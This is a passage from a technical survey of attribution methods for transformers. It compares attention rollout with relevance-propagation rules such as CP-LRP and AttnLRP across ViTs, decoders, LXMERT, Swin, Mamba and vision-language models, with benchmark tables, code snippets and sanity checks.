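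Attention changes the total relevance whenever the attention scores vary together with the token vectors, which they usually do, since the network computes the scores from those vectors. Layer normalization is worse because it divides a vector by its own spread, so doubling the vector leaves the output almost unchanged, and the gradient in that direction is close to zero. The total relevance is multiplied by ε / (ε + variance), where ε is the small constant in the normalization formula. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 10⁻⁶, about a millionth of the relevance remains.

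Conservative propagation, or CP-LRP, treats the attention weights and the normalization's divisor as constants during the backward pass. Attention then becomes a linear layer with the attention weights as its weights, so the basic rule applies. For example, suppose [CLS] attends to patch a with weight 0.2 and patch b with weight 0.8, and their values are 3 and 0.25 in the only dimension that matters. The contributions are 0.6 and 0.2, so a gets 75% of the relevance passing through this step, whereas rollout would favour b by four to one.

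In PyTorch, `detach()` makes a quantity constant for the backward pass, so the method takes only a few changes:

```python
# in every attention layer
A = torch.softmax(Q @ K.transpose(-2, -1) / d**0.5, dim=-1).detach()
# in every normalization layer
y = (x - x.mean(-1, keepdim=True)) / (x.var(-1, keepdim=True, unbiased=False) + eps).sqrt().detach()
# after the forward pass; tokens = the vectors entering layer 1
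grad, = torch.autograd.grad(logits[0, target], tokens)
relevance = (tokens * grad).sum(-1)
```

The backward pass carries relevance through all the layers, including the feed-forward sublayers, without multiplying attention matrices together. It is usually slightly faster than ordinary Gradient × Input because it computes fewer gradients.

Ali and colleagues ran two tests on nine datasets of text, molecules and handwritten digits. The activation test starts with an empty input, restores the most relevant tokens first and records the probability of the correct class. The pruning test removes tokens with the smallest absolute scores first and records the squared change in the model's output. The table covers two sets of film reviews.

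| Method | IMDB, activation (higher is better) | SST-2, activation (higher is better) | SST-2, pruning (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.673 | 0.664 | 3.97 |
| Rollout | 0.738 | 0.713 | 2.43 |
| Attention flow | – | 0.711 | 2.52 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.872 | 0.821 | 2.26 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 2.10 |
| Constant attention only | 0.911 | 0.855 | 2.02 |
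| Constant normalization only | 0.935 | 0.907 | 1.78 |
| Both (CP-LRP) | 0.939 | 0.908 | 1.56 |

CP-LRP had the best score in both tests on all nine datasets. In the activation test, rollout and flow scored closer to random order than to CP-LRP. When a graph transformer classified the digits, rollout did worse than random order in the pruning test (115.2 compared with 69.8).

Most of the improvement in activation scores comes from holding the normalization constant. Holding only the attention weights constant slightly lowers the score on IMDB. Gradient × Input, which violates conservation badly, beats gradient-weighted rollout in all three columns, so a method can rank tokens well without preserving total relevance.

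### Relevance for queries and keys

Treating attention weights as constants leaves queries and keys with no relevance, so a token that only steers attention towards another token receives none for doing so. In AttnLRP, Achtibat and colleagues add rules for propagating relevance through the attention weights to the queries and keys.

For the product O = AV, they divide each term's relevance equally between its two factors. The share of an attention weight is

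R(A_ji) = Σ_p A_ji V_ip R(O_jp) / (2 O_jp)

and the formula for a value is the same, except that it sums over j. The 2 in the denominator removes the doubling. In the earlier example, the weight and the value get 1.5 each.

For the softmax, let s_i be an attention score before the softmax and A_i the resulting weight. The rule is

R(s_i) = s_i (R(A_i) − A_i Σ_k R(A_k))

Suppose scores of 0 and 1.386 give weights of 0.2 and 0.8, and these weights have relevances of 0.1 and 0.9. AttnLRP then assigns the scores relevances of 0 and about 0.14. The remaining 0.86 goes to a constant term, because a softmax produces equal weights even when all the scores are zero. Other rules pass all the relevance back to the scores, which works badly. On one question to the language model LLaMA 2, they produced relevances as large as 10¹⁵, while AttnLRP's stayed between −4 and 4.

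Whether AttnLRP conserves relevance depends on how one counts the constant term. Achtibat and colleagues regard the relevance assigned to that term as preserved. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) count only the relevance that remains on the input side. In their ablation, AttnLRP retained 29% of the relevance and CP-LRP retained 82%.

AttnLRP passes relevance through normalization layers unchanged, which is equivalent to treating the divisor as a constant. In ViTs it also uses the γ-rule for linear layers outside attention, because the plain ε-rule gives noisy maps.

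### Results against rollout

Achtibat and colleagues tested the maps on 3,200 ImageNet photos. They set pixels to zero in two orders, most relevant first and least relevant first, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's class score. A larger area indicates a better map, and random maps score about 0.

| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | ViT-L/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 1.31 | 1.41 | 1.90 |
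| Gradient-weighted rollout | 2.60 | 2.86 | 2.69 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | 4.35 | 4.90 |
| CP-LRP, ε-rule | 2.53 | 4.96 | 4.07 |
| CP-LRP, γ-rule | 6.06 | 6.97 | 5.99 |
| AttnLRP, γ-rule | 6.19 | 7.17 | 6.06 |

AttnLRP scores more than four times as high as rollout on ViT-B/16. It also beats KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from 2,000 altered versions of each image. But the γ-rule accounts for most of AttnLRP's lead on this model. Adding it to CP-LRP raises the score from 2.53 to 6.06, and the new rules for attention then add only another 0.13. Achtibat and colleagues suggest skipping the softmax in ViTs when speed matters. The attention rules helped more in LLaMA 2, where they and the rules for its gated feed-forward sublayers raised the score on IMDB from 1.72 to 2.50.

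The comparison isn't entirely even. The test removes single pixels, and LRP scores every pixel while rollout gives only one score per patch. KernelSHAP does well with about 100 regions per image, though, so coarse maps can score much higher than rollout. The researchers also chose LRP's γ values using this kind of test. They tuned rollout too, but with an option that sets the highest attention weights to zero, whereas the usual practice is to discard low ones.

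You et al. compared tokens' relevance scores with the effect of removing each token on its own from film reviews classified by BERT. CP-LRP agreed with these effects better than AttnLRP did, although AttnLRP does better when tokens are removed cumulatively. Treating attention as constant helped most in the middle and late layers.

They also proved that AttnLRP can give different scores to networks that compute the same function. For example, in the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, the equal split gives the three factors scores of 6, 6 and 12 if the network multiplies 2 and 3 first, but 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies 3 and 4 first. In both cases, setting any one factor to zero would lower the output by 24. Standard attention has a softmax between its two products, which prevents simple regrouping, but some linear attention models drop the softmax and allow either order. You et al. trained small models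 of this kind on handwritten digits, and the two orders did give different scores.

### Relevance for positions

If propagation continues from a ViT's first layer to the pixels but ignores the position embedding added to each patch, the embedding's share of the relevance is lost. *Revisiting LRP* uses the basic rule for addition to assign it a share. If the patch contributes 3 and the position 1 in some dimension, a relevance of 8 splits into 6 and 2. Models with rotary encodings encode position by rotating the queries and keys in every layer, so the method collects position relevance from each layer separately. A token's final score is the sum of its positive content relevance and its positive position relevance.

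The table compares this method with AttnLRP on DeiT. The deletion scores are for the predicted class.

| Model and method | mIoU (higher is better) | Positive test (lower is better) | Negative test (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Base, AttnLRP | 50.10 | 10.78 | 52.19 |
| DeiT-Base, with positions | 51.40 | 9.92 | 54.97 |
| DeiT-Small, AttnLRP | 50.00 | 10.51 | 50.66 |
| DeiT-Small, with positions | 51.70 | 9.14 | 53.48 |
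| DeiT-Tiny, AttnLRP | 52.85 | 2.80 | 43.83 |
| DeiT-Tiny, with positions | 55.92 | 3.58 | 50.13 |

Adding position relevance improves the results in every column except the positive test on DeiT-Tiny. It also makes the maps look less fragmented, because it tends to cover whole objects.

It is less clear that positions themselves explain the gain. Masking a patch removes its pixels but leaves its position embedding in place, so the deletion test doesn't directly check position relevance. How the scores are added up also matters. On LLaMA 2 with film reviews, the method scored 0.796 in an activation test, compared with 0.779 for AttnLRP. Without separately collecting positive scores from each layer, its score fell to 0.759, below AttnLRP.

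Except for DeiT-Tiny with positions, the mIoU figures are lower than the 55.42 that rollout reached on ViT-Base. The comparison isn't fair because the models differ, but it is consistent with the idea that a map can predict the effect of deletion well and still outline objects poorly.

### The cost of custom rules

Running LRP takes about as long as a forward and a backward pass. Preparing the model takes more work, since every type of operation needs a suitable rule. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes an implementation from 2022 that used LRP rules only inside attention and had none for the activation function of the feed-forward sublayers. Code like this runs without an error because automatic differentiation uses ordinary gradients wherever a rule is missing.

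Nishankar and colleagues applied AttnLRP to five models that shrink or divide the token grid, without adding rules for those operations. The relevance at the input added up to zero on four of the models and to 3.08 times the class score on the fifth, Swin-B. The highest-scoring pixel still fell on the object in 80% to 98% of the photos, so a test of location would not have revealed the fault.

Nishankar and colleagues' method sorts operations into four types: linear maps, products of two computed tables, normalizations or gates, and rearrangements of tokens. Each type has one rule, so supporting a new model mostly means labelling its modules. On the same five models, between 13% and 77% of the class score reached the pixels. Exact conservation would give 100%, and they attribute the shortfall to the γ-rule in the convolutional layers and the patch embedding. Results on ordinary ViTs are mixed.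 For ViT-B, the highest-scoring pixel fell on the object in 70% of photos, compared with 78% for AttnLRP and 64% for rollout. For DeiT-B, the figures were 90%, 84% and 48%.

*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) attaches rules to the individual operations that PyTorch records during the forward pass, rather than to a model's modules, which avoids writing new code for every architecture. LXT, the library that accompanies AttnLRP, supports LLaMA and many other models, and includes a slower version with the rules written out. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) applies the AttnLRP rules to models that take both images and text.

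Tuning adds work for vision models. Achtibat and colleagues searched over rules and γ values for each type of layer. The same settings (0.25 for the patch embedding and 0.05 for most linear layers) worked best on all three ViTs they tested, but they warn that other models may need different settings. Memory can also be a limit, because the backward pass needs stored activations. With long inputs, the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 needed more than the 160 gigabytes available on four GPUs.

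A quick check is to divide the sum of the input relevances by the class score. A ratio of exactly zero or well above 1 suggests that a rule is missing. In timm, for example, some normalization layers have their own forward function, so a change to the parent class doesn't affect them. One such layer is enough to make the relevance of every token sum to zero, so Nishankar and colleagues stop the program whenever a normalization layer runs without its rule.

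## Adapting the maps to decoders, image-text models and windowed attention

In ViT-Base, every token can attend to every other, all tokens belong to one sequence, and the number of tokens stays the same from layer to layer. Rollout relies on all three conditions, but language models, image-text models and many newer vision models do not meet at least one of them.

### Why early tokens collect weight in decoders

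A decoder generates text one token at a time, and its causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The model predicts the next token from the final state of the last token, so the map comes from the last row of the combined matrix instead of a [CLS] row.

Suppose attention is perfectly even, so token i gives a weight of 1/i to each of the first i tokens. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, uses this matrix to model an untrained decoder. With four tokens, the last row of the rollout looks like this:

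| Layers and residual weight | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, r = 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 layers, r = 0 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 12 layers, r = 0.5 | 0.925 | 0.059 | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| 12 layers, r = 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.39 |

Standard rollout over 12 layers gives the first token 92% of the weight, even though the tokens' content has no effect in this example. Token 1's input can reach token 4 directly or through tokens 2 and 3, while token 4's own input can reach it only by staying at position 4 in every layer.

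This is the convergence of rows described earlier. The first token can attend only to itself, so the first row of the rollout is always (1, 0, 0, …), and if all the rows converge, they must converge to this one. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a network of attention layers without residual connections, the first token's share approaches 1 as depth grows, whatever the text. Limiting each token to a window of recent tokens slows this down but doesn't prevent it. If all tokens can read the first K tokens, the weight collects on those K tokens together.

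Position encodings that favour nearby tokens instead move weight towards the current token. If attention falls by a factor of e^m with each token of distance, the analysis by Wu and colleagues puts the peak of the combined attention about t/(e^m − 1) tokens back after t + 1 layers. For m = 0.5, that is 17 tokens back in a 12-layer model and 35 in a 24-layer one, so depth still moves the weight towards the start.

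### Correcting for position

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow only on encoders and warned that both would favour the initial tokens in a decoder. They advised first normalizing by the receptive field, the set of tokens each position can attend to, but didn't give a formula.

Metzger and colleagues propose that attention flow should give every input token a score of c when every edge has the same capacity c. To achieve this, they divide the flow from token m to the prediction of token n by 1 + (O − (n − m)) − m, where O is the number of output tokens. But m cancels out, so the divisor is the same for every input token and the ranking doesn't change. With equal capacities and at least two layers, the raw flow is c(n − m), so dividing by n − m would meet their condition.

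They still found that the first token dominated in GPT-2 and DialogPT, whatever the input. They suggest that DialogPT may benefit from this because it was trained on short Reddit conversations. The causal mask is a simpler explanation that also applies to GPT-2.

For rollout, one could divide each token's score by the score it would get under even attention. In the 12-layer example with r = 0.5, a score of 0.05 for token 3 would be about four times its score under even attention, while a score of 0.8 for token 1 would be slightly below its own. This takes little compute, but it would need a deletion test, because early tokens may really have more influence.

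In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) used gradients to measure the influence of each position in ten language models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. Influence often followed a U-shape, highest at the start and end of the prompt. Chowdhury found the same pattern in untrained Qwen2 and GPT-2 networks, so the shape doesn't depend on anything the models learned. A correction that removed every effect of position would therefore remove some real influence too.

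A better residual weight solves much of the problem without such a correction. Herasimchyk and colleagues calculate the attention update's share in each layer as

(‖new state‖ + ‖update‖ − ‖old state‖) / (2‖new state‖)

With an old state of 4, an update of +1 gets a share of 0.2 and an update of −1 gets 0. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the distance between rollout's position profile and measured influence was 0.62 without residual connections, 0.60 with r = 0.5, and 0.09 with measured shares. This distance is how far the weight would have to move on average to make the two match, as a fraction of the prompt's length.

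This is strong evidence against using r = 0.5 in decoders, but weaker evidence for any single map, because the profiles average over many prompts and, by design, leave out most of the content.

### One map for a whole answer

Each token of a generated answer has its own map. The map for token n comes from row n − 1, because the model predicts token n from the final state at position n − 1. Using row n by mistake gives the map for token n + 1. For rollout, one forward pass over the prompt and answer provides all the rows, since later tokens can't affect earlier rows. Gradient-based methods need a backward pass for each generated token.

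The maps can change a lot within one answer. When GPT-2 continued "My name is John, my profession is", Metzger and colleagues saw the flow shift heavily towards "profession" as the model predicted "doctor".

A plain average of the maps would give "the" and "of" as much influence as "mustard" in an answer about a jar of mustard. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) selects the tokens that depend on the image, which it identifies by a large difference between their log-probabilities given the real image and given an image with no useful information. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, object that a token's probability can rise and then fall as more of the image appears, so comparing only the two extremes can miss this dependence. They track the probability while revealing the image region by region.

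Shen (2025), in *GLIMPSE*, keeps every token's map but weights it in proportion to the token's probability times its average relevance to the prompt. The maps come from gradient-weighted attention, with extra weights for heads and layers. On VQA-HAT, a dataset of where people look when answering questions about images, Shen reports a rank correlation with the human maps more than 46% higher than that of earlier methods. This comparison tests plausibility, and the gain may be weak evidence of faithfulness because weighting by relevance to the prompt also favours whatever the question mentions, which is probably where people look.

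### Rules for co-attention

LXMERT, a model that answers questions about images, keeps its text and image tokens in separate streams. Each stream has self-attention layers, and in co-attention layers the tokens of one stream attend to those of the other. A co-attention matrix has a row for each attending token and a column for each token in the other stream, so it is usually rectangular and doesn't fit into the ordinary rollout product.

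In their 2021 paper, Chefer and colleagues therefore keep four matrices. Rᵗᵗ and Rⁱⁱ record how text depends on text and how the image depends on the image, and both start as the identity. Rᵗⁱ records how text depends on the image, Rⁱᵗ records the reverse, and both start at zero. Let q be the stream that is reading, k the other stream, and Ā the gradient-weighted attention from the self-attention rule. A self-attention layer in stream q makes two updates:

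R^qq ← R^qq + Ā R^qq

R^qk ← R^qk + Ā R^qk

The second is necessary because a text token that has already read from the image passes on image information when other text tokens read from it. When q reads from k in a co-attention layer, the updates are

R^qk ← R^qk + (R̄^qq)ᵀ Ā R̄^kk

R^qq ← R^qq + Ā R^kq

In the first, q attends to tokens in stream k, and R̄^kk traces those tokens back to the stream's original inputs. The second accounts for information that passed from the text stream to the image stream and back, or from image to text and back.

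The bar on R̄^kk means subtracting the identity, rescaling each row to sum to 1, and adding the identity back. Without the rescaling, the identity would outweigh the mixing between tokens, because multiplying by gradients makes the other entries small. Suppose image regions x and y have both read only from x, with a gradient-weighted value of 0.02, and [CLS] then reads x with a value of 0.1 and y with 0.3. The product ĀR̄^kk gives x a score of 0.5 and y a score of 0.3. Without the rescaling, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.3, because almost all of y's content would be attributed to y itself.

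The factor (R̄^qq)ᵀ is harder to justify. Counting paths would give only ĀR̄^kk, since earlier mixing among the text tokens doesn't change what they now read from the image. With the factor, a text token also gets credit for the image attention of other text tokens that had read from it. Chefer and colleagues say their ablation supports including it.

LXMERT's [CLS] token is in the text stream, so its row of Rᵗⁱ gives the map over the image. Models such as VisualBERT, which put text and image tokens in one sequence, need only the self-attention rule. DETR is an object detector with an encoder and a decoder. Each decoder token represents a possible object, and its row of the decoder-to-encoder matrix gives the map for that object.

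### Why rollout fails on LXMERT and DETR

Chefer and colleagues ran deletion tests on LXMERT with 10,000 questions, removing either image or text tokens. As before, a lower score is better on the positive test and a higher score is better on the negative one.

| Method | Image, positive | Image, negative | Text, positive | Text, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 54.17 | 61.34 | 32.56 | 38.32 |
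| Rollout | 57.23 | 58.64 | 39.29 | 32.05 |
| Gradients with LRP weights | 52.75 | 61.46 | 21.68 | 48.24 |
| Co-attention rules | 51.10 | 63.24 | 21.61 | 48.70 |

The image scores are close partly because LXMERT can answer many questions from the text alone. A random ranking would score the same on both tests, on average. Rollout's image scores differ by 1.4 points, compared with 12.1 for the new rules, so its ranking is barely better than random. Its text ranking is worse than random, because removing the lowest-scoring words lowered accuracy more than removing the highest-scoring ones.

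For DETR, they turned the map of each detected object into a mask and compared it with the true outline on 5,000 COCO photos. Average precision, which rewards masks that overlap enough with the right objects, was 13.1 for the new rules, 7.2 for gradients with LRP weights, 5.6 for raw attention and 0.1 for rollout. The test was lenient, accepting an overlap of 0.2 instead of the usual 0.5 and leaving out small objects.

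The way they extended rollout explains much of its failure. The original method has no rule for co-attention, so they took only the last co-attention matrix and multiplied it on both sides by the rollouts of the self-attention layers:

R^qk = (R^qq)ᵀ Ā R^kk

This ignores all earlier co-attention layers. In DETR, raw attention uses the same last matrix without the two outer factors and scores 5.6, so those factors must be ruining the map. The encoder's rollout spreads each region's score over the image, and does so more if the rollout's rows have converged. The decoder's rollout mixes the maps of different objects, which is especially harmful when each object needs its own mask.

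A fairer version of rollout would put both streams into one large matrix. In a co-attention layer, each text row would then have 0.5 on its own token and spread the other 0.5 over the image tokens, and the layer matrices could be multiplied as usual. Chefer and colleagues didn't test this, so the score of 0.1 applies only to their extension of rollout.

### Windows and merged patches

*Swin Transformer* (2021) introduced a vision model that computes attention within small windows of the image and shifts the windows between layers. Between stages, the model merges each 2 by 2 group of neighbouring patches into one token. For a 224 by 224 image, the first merge reduces 3,136 tokens to 784.

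*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* didn't apply rollout to Swin, partly because Swin computes attention within windows. One can still multiply the attention matrices across layers by writing each as a full matrix with zeros between tokens in different windows. The window shifts then connect the windows over several layers.

Merging is the real obstacle, because a 784 by 784 matrix can't multiply a 3,136 by 3,136 one. The solution is to put a 784 by 3,136 matrix P between them, in which each row has four entries of 1/4, one for each patch that went into the merged token:

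R = Â₂ P Â₁

Multiplying by P averages the four corresponding rows of Â₁. Nguyen, Lee and Kim (2023) do this with gradient-weighted attention in *Inspecting Explainability of Transformer Models with Additional Statistical Information*. They sum the rows of the result to get the map, because Swin averages its final tokens before classifying.

At first, all the relevance went to the four corners of the image. Nguyen and colleagues blame layer normalization, which divides each token's vector by its standard deviation. Tokens in the corners had unusually large deviations, so normalization shrank them, but the map still counted their attention in full. Dividing each column of the attention matrix by that token's standard deviation improved the results:

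| Map for Swin | mIoU | Positive test | Negative test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.06 | 43.17 | 57.11 |
| With division by standard deviation | 49.38 | 37.83 | 62.11 |
| The same, with another layer included | 54.19 | 35.98 | 66.87 |

On ViT, the same correction raised mIoU from 58.34 to 62.95 but improved the deletion scores by less than a point. Nguyen and colleagues also rescaled each matrix so that all its entries together sum to 1, which gives long paths very little weight. Some of the improvement may come from this rescaling.

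The equal quarters in P are another simplification, because Swin's merging layer has learned weights and may use the four patches unequally. Relevance propagation can account for those weights. Nishankar and colleagues do this by applying their rule for linear layers to the four joined vectors.

### Attention matrices for state-space models

State-space models such as Mamba have no attention weights at all. They carry a running state h along the sequence and update it at each token. For a single channel, with one number in the state, the update is

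h_t = a_t h_{t−1} + b_t x_t, y_t = c_t h_t

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, showed that writing out the recurrence gives a table much like an attention matrix. The coefficient of input x_j in output y_i is

α_ij = c_i (a_i · … · a_{j+1}) b_j

For example, if every a is 0.5 and every b and c is 1, the third row is (0.25, 0.5, 1). In Mamba these quantities depend on the input, so the table changes from image to image, as attention does. Vision Mamba processes the image in both directions, and adding the two tables removes the causal restriction.

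For rollout, Ali and colleagues average each layer's tables over all channels, add the identity and multiply the results across layers. But the entries can be negative and the rows don't sum to 1, so the result isn't a set of proportions and the residual connection's share differs between tokens. The tables also leave out Mamba's gate, which rescales the output, and an earlier convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens.

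The deletion scores below are for small versions of Vision Mamba and ViT. Raw attention here means attention averaged over all layers, and the class-specific maps also use gradients.

| Map | Mamba, positive | Mamba, negative | ViT, positive | ViT, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 17.27 | 34.03 | 20.69 | 40.77 |
| Rollout | 18.81 | 41.86 | 20.59 | 43.53 |
| Class-specific | 16.62 | 39.63 | 15.35 | 48.09 |

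Rollout on Mamba does much better than raw attention on the negative test and slightly worse on the positive one. The scores don't show which model is easier to explain, because Mamba seems to lose accuracy faster when patches are blacked out, whatever order they are blacked out in. Patches near Mamba's [CLS] token also had more influence on it on average, whether the token was in the middle or at the end of the sequence.

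### Large vision-language models

Models such as LLaVA run an image through a vision encoder and place the resulting image tokens before the text in a decoder. A rollout through the decoder has two problems that don't depend on the text. First, the causal mask biases the scores towards the earliest image tokens, which come from the top of the image if the patches are in reading order. Second, the vision encoder has already mixed information from different patches into each image token, so tracing the scores back to the original patches also requires the encoder's attention matrices.

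Attention in image-text models can be a poor guide to importance. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found no significant correlation between how strongly a head attends to the image and how much it contributes to the answer. This weakens the case for fusion methods that weight heads by their attention to image tokens.

Adding gradients and combining layers doesn't remove all the misleading spots. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Adaptive Attention Calibration* (2025) applied the 2021 relevance rules to a completely black image, and more than half of the relevance went to fewer than 10% of the image tokens. Computing a map for a blank image with the same prompt is therefore a useful check, since spots that appear in both this map and the original image's map probably don't reflect the image's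 content.

There is still little direct testing of combined attention maps in these models. *Seeing It or Not?* (2025) found that a relevance map built from all the layers of LLaVA-1.5 was steadier and often better than single-layer attention in deletion and insertion tests, but the paper tested only eight samples.

Chen and colleagues ran larger tests of other methods, comparing their own, EAGLE, with LLaVA-CAM, which uses gradients and activations, and iGOS++, which optimizes a mask. EAGLE cuts the image into regions and searches for those that best preserve the answer when shown alone and damage it most when removed. Each cell gives the insertion score (higher is better), then the deletion score (lower is better), for captions of COCO photos.

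| Model | LLaVA-CAM | iGOS++ | EAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.530 / 0.532 | 0.529 / 0.517 | 0.597 / 0.455 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.561 / 0.546 | 0.560 / 0.507 | 0.701 / 0.460 |
| InternVL3.5 4B | 0.612 / 0.624 | 0.627 / 0.573 | 0.767 / 0.465 |

A random order would again give about equal scores on the two tests, so LLaVA-CAM's rankings are close to random on all three models. EAGLE does much better, but it searches for almost exactly what the tests measure. It also takes 4 to 13 minutes per caption on these models, while LLaVA-CAM takes less than a minute. The comparison doesn't include rollout or the 2021 relevance rules, so we can't tell from it how much of EAGLE's advantage a faster attention map could recover.

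## Checking that the map depends on the class and on the trained weights

A map that explains a classification should change when it is computed for a different class and when random weights replace the trained ones. Checking this takes less computation than a full deletion test. But these checks can only rule a map out, because a map may depend on both the class and the weights and still rank the patches badly.

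### Two classes in one image

One way to test whether a map depends on the class is to use a photo of a cat and a dog for which the model gives both classes a high score, and compare the map for "cat" with the map for "dog". Rank correlation is a convenient measure because gradient-based maps for different classes often differ in scale. For rollout, attention flow and raw attention, the correlation is exactly 1 because the calculation doesn't use the class, so there is no point in running the test on them.

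For other methods, a low correlation isn't enough, because adding different random noise for each class would also lower it. The scores should move towards the right animal, which one can check by calculating each animal's share of the total. In the three-token example, patch a's share of the two patches' gradient-weighted scores falls from 70% for class 1 to 43% for class 2, as it should, because the class 2 gradients favour b.

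The two classes also need separate evidence. Maps for two breeds of spaniel could rightly be almost identical if the photo shows one dog.

Chefer and colleagues show such pairs of maps for a dog and a cat, and for an elephant and a zebra. Only Grad-CAM and their own method gave clearly different maps for the two classes, and they found Grad-CAM's maps unconvincing. LRP's maps hardly changed with the class, even though LRP starts from the chosen class's score, so Chefer and colleagues call its variants class-agnostic in practice. Including the class in the formula therefore doesn't guarantee a class-specific map, and any method described as class-specific is worth testing.

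### Deletion scores for the correct class

As a second check, Chefer and colleagues ran the deletion test on ImageNet once with maps for the predicted class and once with maps for the correct class. They repeated this in 2021 for the rule that uses only gradients.

| Method | Positive, predicted class | Positive, correct class | Negative, predicted class | Negative, correct class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
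| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 33.56 | 41.52 | 42.02 |
| LRP down to the input | 41.94 | 41.93 | 43.49 | 43.49 |
| Partial LRP | 19.64 | 19.64 | 50.49 | 50.49 |
| Gradients with LRP weights | 17.03 | 16.04 | 54.16 | 55.04 |
| Gradients only | 17.32 | 16.72 | 54.61 | 55.67 |

On the positive test, where lower is better, giving the two gradient-weighted methods the correct class improves their scores by 0.99 and 0.60 points. These gains are small compared with the roughly 3 points that separate either method from rollout.

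However, the test is unlikely to show a large gain. When the model classifies a photo correctly, the maps for the correct and predicted classes are the same, so the whole gain comes from misclassified photos. If the model gets a fifth of the photos wrong, a gain of 0.99 points overall means about 5 points on those photos. The scores of the two LRP variants barely change, which suggests that their rankings hardly depend on the class even for misclassified photos.

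### Photos with two classes

Photos with two labelled objects make a stronger test, because a method can't do well just by finding an object. In March 2026, Su and Luo removed patches one at a time from ImageNet photos and from VOC and COCO photos containing two classes. Their faithfulness score is the gap between the negative and positive areas. Their "LRP" is the 2020 method that combines gradients with LRP weights.

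| Photos | Rollout | LRP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| VOC, two classes | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| COCO, two classes | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.22 |

The difference between the methods is more informative than rollout's drop from 0.27 to 0.15, since the datasets differ in other ways too. LRP has some advantages unrelated to the class, such as using the values and the feed-forward sublayers, but it also has them on ImageNet, where it leads by only 0.07. Most of the increase in its lead to 0.25 therefore probably comes from the second object.

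About three-quarters of LRP's lead on VOC comes from the positive test, where the area is 0.71 for rollout and 0.52 for LRP. One would expect this if many of rollout's early removals fall on the wrong object and leave the evidence for the target class in place.

Su and Luo also measured how well the maps outline the target object, but these results were less clear. On ImageNet, the overlap with the true region (IoU) was 0.36 for rollout and 0.20 for LRP. On VOC, LRP scored higher, with 0.17 compared with 0.07 for rollout. On COCO, rollout was slightly ahead, with 0.13 compared with 0.12 for LRP.

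### Replacing the trained weights

Edge detection is an old image-processing technique that marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no trained model, but its output can look a lot like an explanation, because the outline of a bird is also where people expect a bird classifier to look. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a randomization test to catch methods that work like edge detectors:

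1. Compute the map for the trained model.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and compute the map again for the same image.
3. Randomize the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights remain.
4. At every stage, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

Besides this cascading version, there is another that randomizes one layer at a time and leaves the others unchanged. It can show which layers a map depends on. Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity using rank correlation, with and without the signs of the scores, and SSIM, an index that compares local patterns in two images.

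"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested several methods on Inception v3, a convolutional network, while randomizing its weights in 17 stages. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed. Guided backpropagation, which drops negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map even when all the weights were random. Gradient × input and integrated gradients fell in between. Their maps still showed the bird in the test image after several stages, but their signed rank correlation with the original maps dropped to zero almost immediately. An image multiplied by random numbers still looks like the image, so judging these maps by eye would have been misleading.

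They also shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. The shuffled labels are unrelated to the images, so a map that stays the same can't explain how the model connects images to labels. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence.

### Which weights a rollout map depends on

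For rollout, we can work out much of the result without running the test. A weight can change the map only by changing an attention matrix. A block's attention matrices depend on its query and key weights, the normalization before them, and the token vectors that enter the block, which depend on every weight in the blocks below.

In ViT-Base, the values, output projections and feed-forward weights of blocks 1 to 11 affect the map because they change the tokens that later blocks compare. The classifier and the same kinds of weight in block 12 don't affect any attention matrix, because none is computed from their outputs. These weights number about 6.7 million, or 8% of the model. Randomizing all of them would reduce accuracy to chance but leave every rollout, attention flow and raw attention map unchanged. Gradient-weighted maps normally change at the first stage, because the gradients pass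 through the classifier.

This also provides a simple test of the code. If randomizing only the classifier changes a rollout map, something is wrong, such as dropout still being active. Randomizing the value weights takes more care because the timm library stores a block's query, key and value weights in a single matrix, so reinitializing that layer will change the map. The value weights are the last third of the matrix's rows, and only those rows should be overwritten.

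The three-token example shows what happens at later stages. Suppose random queries and keys spread attention evenly, as small initial weights roughly do.

| Weights replaced | [CLS] | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.335 | 0.315 |
| Classifier, and layer 2 values, output projection and feed-forward weights | 0.35 | 0.335 | 0.315 |
| The same, plus layer 2 queries and keys | 0.467 | 0.333 | 0.2 |
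| All weights in both layers | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Patch a still leads when all the weights in layer 2 are random, so comparing the patch rankings would show no change. The lead disappears only when the weights in layer 1 are random too.

The same effect can be stronger in deep models. The upper layers hardly affect a converged rollout, so the test correctly shows little change in the map until the randomization reaches the lower layers.

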